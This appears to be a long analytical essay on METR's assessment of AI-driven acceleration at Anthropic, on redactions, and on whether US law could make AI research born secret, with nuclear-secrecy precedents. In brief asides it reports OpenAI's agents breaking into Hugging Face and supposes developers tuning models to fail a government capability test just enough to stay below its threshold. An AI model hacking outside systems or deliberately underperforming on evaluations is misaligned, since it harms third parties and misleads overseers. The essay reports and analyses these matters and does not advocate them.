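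METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the first explanation is right, 1.9 is probably too high. The two figures also don't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, because METR did not receive the rivals' internal scores as part of the assessment.

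The 80% is a subjective estimate. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli, who attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI after allowing for research compute, could still be right, because research compute also includes the compute used for experiments. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

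In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the figure is less at odds with a doubling of overall progress than it looks. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

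Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more out of each chip. Suppose each used to add one unit of growth a year. For total growth to double to four units while compute still adds one, better methods must add three, so researchers must find them three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally in finding them, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra allows for uncertainty and puts the figure at four to nine, then raises it to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. This is close to the staff's own answer, but the staff's figure comes from emoji votes and Cotra's from assumed exponents, so their agreement is weak evidence.

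In the assessment, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it described in October for METR's employee-like access. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

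Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of its conclusions matched McCandlish's own. The explanation is plausible, since a competitor could use a chart of which methods had improved most to decide where to look. A single total for algorithmic progress, without the methods behind it, seems less likely to help a rival much.

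The redactions also removed most of METR's argument that AI is the main cause of the current pace, as Cotra notes. Even the full evidence might not persuade everyone, because METR says much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### The case for a delayed training gain

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous commentator nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is needed to explain the acceleration. The public frontier on the ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding agents at the time, because they weren't yet good enough.

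The 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI, according to nostalgebraist's breakdown by developer. Anthropic's public scores did not begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, about a year apart, and Anthropic may have been later to benefit fully from the same training method. If so, the 2025 acceleration can be explained without AI doing much of the research.

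Other public evidence fits this reading fairly well. Epoch AI analyzed four measures of capability and found acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. METR's finding of a doubling is also limited to well-specified tasks.

OpenAI's recent scores fit less well with a single speed-up in 2024, after which they should have kept rising at a steady rate. Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's best public model rose only 0.3 points in the two months before October 2025, when it stood at 150.3. It then rose 11.4 points in 198 days, reaching 161.7 in April 2026, a rate of about 21 points a year. But two months is a very short period for comparison, and each score has a margin of two or three points, so this is only a hint that something new affected both companies.

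METR and nostalgebraist disagree less about late 2025 than about what has happened since. If reinforcement learning explains nearly all of the speedup, Anthropic's pace should settle at about twice the old rate. If AI assistance explains most of it, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. Another year of scores, even from public models, could help distinguish these explanations, provided that Anthropic keeps releasing such models.

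### What the access added

Outsiders could already have guessed at a substantial acceleration. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If each line was as useful as before, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. Mowshowitz points out that an Anthropic system card had already implied a pace of about 1.7 times. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate only to 1.9.

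The extra models mattered more for the shape of the trend. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's scores had been rising by 10 points a year and stood at 150 in October 2025, and that its best public model scored 160 the following April. Growth may have doubled to 20 points a year, or the developer may have had a one-off gain of five points on top of the old trend. Either would explain the April score. By October 2026, the score would be 170 if growth had doubled and 165 if the gain was a one-off, but outsiders couldn't tell which had happened if the developer had released nothing since April.

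Anthropic's unreleased models helped METR with this problem, and made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. METR also knew the date each model became available to most employees. With such dates and scores, an evaluator could calculate the release gap directly, which is impossible with any outside proxy.

However, they don't answer nostalgebraist, who already accepts that the change has lasted and disputes only its cause. Both explanations predict an October score of about 170 in the example, so the likelihood ratio is 1. METR's data on reinforcement learning and training compute might support one of them, but Anthropic removed much of that evidence.

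METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and did not ask to. It worked from Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic's staff, so here it was auditing the company's measurements. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The only support for Anthropic's July estimate of the share that goes to safety work is therefore still the company's own statement.

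### Relying on METR's judgement

METR writes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and many have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's two main figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, barring a deliberate slowdown. In August even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised METR's verdict as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, without saying that this applied only to well-specified tasks.

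METR's record gives some reason to trust it. It has publicly criticised Anthropic's reports, it took no payment for the assessment, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed their contribution. METR secured funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so it is unlikely to need a developer's fees.

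METR needs access that only the developers can give, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company it evaluates, but an organisation that mainly studies internal models can't be wholly independent of the companies that own them.

Developers also decide whether to admit outside evaluators. METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its risk-assessment pilots, but not SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. From October 2025 to early November 2026, METR's list of updates includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's reports, models and systems, three of OpenAI's, and none devoted to Google or Meta alone. Outsiders may therefore learn most about the company most willing to be studied, which may not be the one with the strongest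 model.

More evaluators would help, but they would also increase the security risk, because every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team could repeat a test on the same internal model without publishing anything that would help a rival. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment, which would at least let someone other than METR and the company judge the evidence.

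Nobody can measure concentration from inside a single company. METR is the only evaluator that both Anthropic and OpenAI have named for embedded work, so it may soon be able to compare their best internal models. Whether the public sees the comparison will depend on what each company lets METR publish.

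## The view that secrecy is justified: state classification and the born-secret doctrine

Anthropic may have been right to remove evidence from METR's report if the missing figures would have helped other developers move faster, even though outsiders know less as a result. Some people would go further and have the state keep such information secret by law.

Physicists chose secrecy before any government ordered it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them, although Soviet physicists noticed the gap in publications. Probably the most important paper showed that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that graphite, a form of carbon, can slow them in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. The Americans built their reactors with graphite. German scientists got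 a similar measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If the Americans had published their result, the Germans might have found their mistake.

An AI developer can give away the same kind of help. Suppose ten training methods look equally promising, only one works, and a rival needs a month to test each. Testing them one at a time, the rival will take 5.5 months on average to find it. If the leader publishes the method, the rival needs only one month. If the leader publishes just a high test score, the rival still needs 5.5 months on average, but it has more reason to keep going after five failures.

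Thieves can also use test scores to tell which models are worth stealing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, concluded that all the leading American laboratories were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already had spies or other access inside them. According to War on the Rocks, the report also described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. But if security is that poor, hiding test scores from the public won't do much good, because a spy inside the company can read them.

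Some details of an evaluation are dangerous to publish. A report on whether a model can help make a biological weapon might include the model's best answers, which could be nearly as useful to a terrorist as the model itself. But the evaluators could publish the share of correct answers without the answers themselves. The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for methods, weights and dangerous instructions than for overall scores.

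### What American law can already make secret

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the rules for most classified information in the United States. An official decides that disclosure would harm national security and marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on the likely harm. The order covers information the government produces, owns or controls, including work that contractors do for it. If Anthropic trains a model with its own money, officials can't classify its test scores merely because disclosure would be harmful. But the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, can classify the scores it obtains by testing the same model.

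Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act that replaced it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it. This is the born-secret doctrine. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, contrast it with ordinary classified information, which becomes secret only when the government acts. The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

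- "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" (the 1946 Act did not mention design)
- "the production of special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy"

The definition excludes anything the government has declassified but makes no exception for private work. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified the design and made it illegal to distribute.

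Section 142 of the 1954 Act lets the Department of Energy, which took over this role from the Atomic Energy Commission, declassify Restricted Data if publication would pose no "undue risk" to defence and security. The department has used this power to promote civilian nuclear energy and to help verify arms treaties, and it keeps a public list of its decisions. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Energy and Defense departments can jointly move them to a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name.

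Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States can go to prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to block publication in advance.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency objects to disclosure, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, and the office can renew it for as long as an agency says the national interest requires it (Federal Register, 2025). Some orders mainly prevent exports, while others require the inventor to treat the application as classified material.

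Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of September 2024. The latest total, 6,543 for fiscal year 2025, comes from *Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about patents. The transcript is a weak source, but its total is consistent with the web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (dated 2024 but evidently updated since), which gives 102 new orders and 30 withdrawn ones for fiscal year 2025 (6,471 + 102 − 30 = 6,543).

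These totals consist mostly of old orders that agencies keep renewing. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) put the number of new orders at about 50 a year, out of 600,000 applications. That was close to the 2020 count of 45, but Aftergood's figures show 356 in 2024. Nobody outside the government can say how many concern AI, because officials have not released their current criteria (Federation of American Scientists, *Invention Secrecy 2018*). An AI developer can avoid the law by keeping a training method as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

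### United States v. The Progressive

The government has gone to court only once to defend the born-secret doctrine against a publisher. Howard Morland, a journalist and anti-nuclear activist, wanted to show that the design of the hydrogen bomb was not really secret. Without a security clearance, he read public sources, interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, and worked out the main idea of the Teller–Ulam design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses separate fusion fuel. He wrote it up for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It".

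Early in 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department asked the magazine to leave out the technical parts, and when the editors refused, the government sued. Its lawyers accepted that much of the information was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he didn't think it would let anyone build one at home. He weighed the damage to free speech if he wrongly stopped the magazine against the risk of nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish.

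Warren's reasoning has no obvious limit. He did not estimate how likely the disaster was, and almost any restriction looks reasonable when the alternative is annihilation. A government lawyer could use the same argument against an article about training AI, since some researchers expect AI to kill everyone.

The injunction lasted about six months and failed to keep the secret. During the appeal, a researcher found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs that officials had wrongly declassified and left on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much of the design in a letter to a senator. On September 16 a small newspaper, the Madison *Press Connection*, printed Hansen's letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

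No higher court has ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat such damage as the test for stopping a publication in advance. Warren thought a hydrogen bomb design met that test, but his decision does not bind other courts.

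The lawsuit also helped to confirm the information it was meant to keep secret. Readers might have doubted an amateur's account of the hydrogen bomb, but the government was unlikely to sue over one that was completely wrong. According to Mark and Scher, prosecuting leakers creates a similar problem because a trial can expose more secrets, so officials often deal with leaks quietly.

### What a law on AI secrets would have to define

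The Atomic Energy Act covers AI only where it involves nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think that a model that gave instructions for building a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. The weights of an open model could be born secret if anyone could extract such instructions from them. With a closed model, the developer can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

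KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) describes the ATOMIC Act, a bill from Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs under which Department of Energy laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks before public release. If a model generated Restricted Data, that would count as an "AI nuclear incident". Evaluators would need security clearances to mark the answers, and they might not be able to publish their results in full. But none of this would make a model's skill at programming, mathematics or AI research secret.

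Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law lets an agency classify private AI research in general. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to require reports, is mainly about securing supplies. Courts also now expect Congress to clearly authorize any rule of great economic or political importance, so Congress would have to pass a new law.

Congress would find AI much harder to define than nuclear weapons, because people could do restricted AI work by accident, which rarely happens with plutonium. It could set a compute threshold, but classifying all data about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would cover basic facts about products that huge numbers of people use every day. A capability threshold would apply only after somebody had measured the model, and it could soon be out of date. Mark and Scher say an important federal rule can take up to 90 days of White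 House review, 60 days of public comment and another 90 days of review. In those 240 days, capability would rise by about 12 points at the pace implied by Anthropic's figures for Model 2. Congress could shorten the process, but officials would still have to keep revising the threshold.

Congress could also define what is secret by method, for example as any technique that halves the compute needed to reach a given score. Researchers would not know whether their work was secret until they finished the experiment. The same technique might also have ordinary uses, such as improving a translation app.

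The law would also need a workable way to end secrecy. A bomb design from the 1950s is still dangerous, whereas competitors may rediscover a training method within a year or two. The one-year limit on invention secrecy orders would suit AI better than Restricted Data's indefinite secrecy, as long as officials didn't renew every order automatically.

Weights, code, methods and test results would each need different treatment, partly for constitutional reasons. In *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, a mathematician wanted to publish and teach an encryption program without a government licence. Courts treated the source code, which people can read, as speech, but did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights, though *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The table adds a judgement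 about test results, which they don't discuss.

| What the state might make secret | What a rival could do with it | How easy it is to protect | Likely protection as speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model at once, given enough chips | A very large file that few people need to copy, but impossible to recall once it is out | Weak |
| Training code | Repeat the training, given the data and chips | Hard, because many engineers work with it | Probably some, though perhaps less for a company than for a university |
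| Training methods | Improve its own models | Very hard, because researchers remember them and others can discover them | Strong for academic research |
| Overall test results | Learn what is possible and who has achieved it | Very hard, because a score fits in one sentence | Probably strong, because a score is a plain statement of fact |

Model weights are the best candidate for legal secrecy because they are the most useful to a thief and the easiest to guard. Outsiders also lose little when weights are hidden, since nobody can determine a model's ability from its weights without running it. The case for secrecy is weakest for overall test results, because outsiders need them to measure the frontier and a rival could learn little from them about how to build the model.

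### From a "Manhattan Project" to the Super Intelligence Force

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or surpasses people. Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project* cited this recommendation and discussed how the government might own, fund and secure such a project. A more moderate article in War on the Rocks compared AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities and called for much tighter security, but said a full Manhattan Project might not be necessary.

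Copying the secrecy of Los Alamos would mean changing how AI researchers live as well as what they publish. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the government kept working groups there apart, housed the scientists and their families, and monitored their communications with the outside world. AI companies let far more of their staff use the latest model, and many of those staff are not American.

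Critics think the comparison is a mistake. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer writes that people have called for sweeping political control in every major technological revolution. Sherman (2026) raises a practical objection in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, pointing out that export controls have historically worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods.

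In 2026 the US government made parts of its AI policy secret, though it has not built a Manhattan Project for AI. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. Developers can't opt out of this assessment and may never learn the result, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

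Early access for the government is voluntary. A company can let officials use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Since the timing depends on a planned release, a company that never intended to release a model would have no obvious date for submitting it, and the scheme could miss the models that outsiders can't test.

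The word "voluntary" soon became less convincing. On June 12 the government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The America First Policy Institute reports that the ban included the company's own foreign staff, and that Anthropic responded by cutting off every user. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, cites an AFP report that the government had never before used export controls to withdraw a frontier model. He also reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe compared such models to digital nuclear weapons.

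RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted users, while objecting to this as a long-term arrangement. *License to model* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes the whole system as voluntary review backed by the threat of export controls.

Forlini (2026) reports in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting models. Only companies that might take part would see it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that during the 30-day review, a submitted model would reportedly be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on access by the developer's own employees. If that is right, the review would also briefly restrict internal deployment, which most earlier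 proposals did not. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could read it.

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said it would consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force began work in mid-October on a 120-day timetable and told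 AI companies to report incidents. The timetable would run until about February 2027.

These steps make the government's own measurement secret, but they don't make a company's research secret by law. Anthropic can still publish a score for an unreleased model, and METR can still report on it. However, the government's measurement may become the only one that compares several developers' models on the same test.

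### What outsiders could still publish

The effect on outsiders would depend on which kind of secrecy the state chose. The table compares ordinary classification of the government's own information with a hypothetical law that made data on frontier AI capability and methods secret from the moment it was created.

| Evidence | Under ordinary classification | Under a born-secret law for AI |
|---|---|---|
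| Chip sales, building permits and satellite images | Legal to publish | Probably still legal, unless the government treated the sites as military installations |
| Share prices | Public | Public, though an analyst's conclusions might not be |
| Company filings | Public, except for classified contracts | Spending totals would probably survive, but statements about models' progress might not |
| Job advertisements and visa records | Public | Mostly public |
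| Leaks about internal models | Illegal if they reveal classified information | Illegal for the employee, and perhaps for the journalist |
| Outsiders' tests of public models | Legal to publish | Possibly illegal if the results met the definition |
| Embedded evaluators' reports | Legal to publish, subject to the developer's redactions and without classified material | Legal only with official approval |

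A born-secret law would allow most evidence about what developers buy but forbid most evidence about what they achieve. Even the evidence it allowed could still be restricted in other ways. The president can already designate vital military installations that nobody may photograph without permission, and might designate a data centre, though foreign satellite companies could ignore the rule. The SEC's rules already keep classified information out of company filings. RAND withdrew Alchian's memo on lithium shares even though it used only public prices.

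Under a born-secret rule for AI, outsiders who test public models could, like Morland, work entirely from things that anyone may buy or read and still produce information that the law treats as secret. Publishing a benchmark score for a model on sale to the public might be a crime.

### Speech, checking and power

Mark and Scher think a court would treat enforced classification of AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional. In September 2025, they thought the government lacked hard evidence that AI was destructive enough to justify one. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which makes the danger less speculative, but a hack is still far from the kind of harm Warren had in mind. A law limited to weapons instructions would have a much better chance in court than one that covered benchmark scores.

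Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes. The German error about graphite persisted partly because nobody published the right answer, and a government can keep its own scientists in error by withholding correct results from them. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on how METR did the analysis. If a classified office used only the choices that gave the lowest figure, the president might hear that nothing unusual was happening, and few people could object. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises this problem with the NSA's classified benchmark, and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that nothing requires officials to disclose how they assess a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for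 verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions.

One argument for keeping the NSA's test secret is that developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass, or to fail just enough to stay below the threshold. But the agency could keep the questions secret and still publish its method and the threshold. Otherwise, developers have to guess at the rule. In 1997, a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan described government secrecy as a form of regulation, and in this case companies may be unable to read the rules they are subject to.

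Classification would give people with clearance power over everyone else. If only officials knew which developer was ahead, they could restrict one company and favour another, and the public couldn't tell whether they had acted on a real danger or a political quarrel. This is a current concern because the Pentagon and Anthropic have been in court over the government's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes that dispute as part of an attempt by Washington to regain control of frontier AI through economic coercion.

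Official secrecy could still be safer than purely corporate secrecy. If intelligence officials had tested a company's hidden model, they could raise the alarm before a coup of the kind that Stix and colleagues describe, unless they were part of the plot.

The Manhattan Project is a poor example of secrecy deciding who knows, because it hid the bomb from the next American president more effectively than from Stalin. Harry Truman was vice president for nearly three months without learning what the project was for, and got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. By then Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was already passing information about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

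The United States later found that it could publish warhead totals and still protect bomb designs. In 2010 it declassified the size of its nuclear stockpile, which was 5,113 warheads as of September 2009. A similar rule for AI could make public each developer's best score, or just how many months ahead the leader is, and keep weights, methods and dangerous answers secret. Publishing a score would be slightly riskier than publishing a warhead count, because it might encourage a rival to persist with a method it was about to abandon, but the rival would still have to find the right method itself.

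## First dispute: do measurable inputs predict capability?

Outsiders can count chips, but the count measures how concentrated capability is only if developers with more compute reliably end up with better models. Warhead totals are easier to compare between countries because a warhead is much the same thing in each.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check. It estimates that OpenAI had the most compute at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Among the models Epoch had scored that were released by the end of July 2026, Anthropic's best reached 162.5 on the ECI, OpenAI's 161.7, Google DeepMind's 154.6, Meta's 154.3 and SpaceXAI's 153.9. Anthropic moves from third on compute to first on capability, but the order is otherwise the same. Google DeepMind had about a third more compute than Anthropic, yet its best model was 7.9 points behind, or nearly seven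 months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

The Chinese developer Moonshot fits the compute figures even less well. Its Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July, at least as high as the best models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, although all of China has only slightly more compute than Meta's laboratory, according to Epoch AI's data. Moonshot may have rented chips abroad. Google may also have had a better model in-house, so this comparison tests only public models.

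### From compute to loss

The case for counting compute rests on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly as follows:

loss = floor + a × (efficiency × compute)^−b

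The floor is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because some text is unpredictable. The constants a and b depend on the text and the kind of model. Efficiency means algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets from a given amount of compute, relative to an earlier method set at 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 0.5, a is 0.5, b is 0.1, and compute is in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP gives a loss of 1.00, a run of 10²⁶ gives 0.90, and a run of 10²⁷ gives 0.82. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. But a developer whose methods are ten times as efficient reaches 0.82 with 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who had counted its chips perfectly but knew nothing about its methods would have expected 0.90.

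### How much better methods are worth

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year. The study's range of 5 to 14 months per halving corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The data predate AI coding agents, so the rate may be higher now.

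*My picture of the present in AI* gives a more recent guess that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress. Those two shares imply very different rates of algorithmic improvement. If training compute grew fourfold in a year and accounted for all the remaining progress, better algorithms would be worth a further 8-fold increase in compute at 60%, and a 256-fold increase at 80%.

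Differences between developers are even harder to estimate, because the leading American companies keep the compute behind their models private, and Anthropic removed the estimates of its algorithmic progress from METR's report. Two open-weight models from 2024 give some idea. Meta reported that it trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as much, partly because it uses only a small part of its network for each token. It scored 133 on the ECI, against 129 for Meta's model. Five months of general progress at the 2.8-fold rate would explain a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of about seven between the two companies. That figure is very rough, because the scores also reflect training after the main run and their margins of error overlap.

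### How developers divide their compute

Developers with equal methods could still get different results from the same number of chips, because they also need chips to serve customers and may divide them differently. Suppose four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all AI compute. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest firm puts 80% of its compute into research and the others put in 30%, their research compute is 32, 9, 6 and 3 units. Their shares of research compute are then 64%, 18%, 12% and 6%, which gives an index of 4,600.

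If the largest firm instead puts 30% into research and the others put in 80%, it has 12 units for research and falls to third, behind firms with 24 and 16. The index is then about 2,900, close to its starting value, even though a different firm leads.

The little evidence available suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than this. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion of its $7 billion compute bill for 2024, or roughly 70%, on research and training. Anthropic spent less than a third of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. If both companies still divide their compute this way, total compute is a fair guide to their research compute. Outsiders have no comparable split for Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory or SpaceXAI.

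A company can also change the split without any change that would show in satellite images. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if developers agree to slow down. Even research compute only loosely predicts the next model's capability, because Epoch AI estimates that only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released.

### OpenAI's loss figures

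Loss reflects compute and methods together, so it avoids some of these problems. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published its own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use such figures to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a large body of data. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared standards was more urgent.

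Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate the loss in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in the test text. If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 40% and 20%, the negative logarithms would be 0.22, 0.92 and 1.61, and the loss would be their average, 0.92.

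OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In relative terms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and about 17% a year at the new one.

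METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Mowshowitz gives other reasons for caution in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. That could distort the early part of the curve, but it would not explain a bend two years later.

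If compute grows at a steady rate, scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly. A sharp acceleration therefore suggests that OpenAI's training runs grew unusually fast, that its methods improved, or both. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help outsiders distinguish the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

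OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their fit. Mowshowitz notes that this model's loss is even lower than that of GPT-6.2, the company's best public model. So OpenAI has disclosed only the part of its release gap that is due to pretraining.

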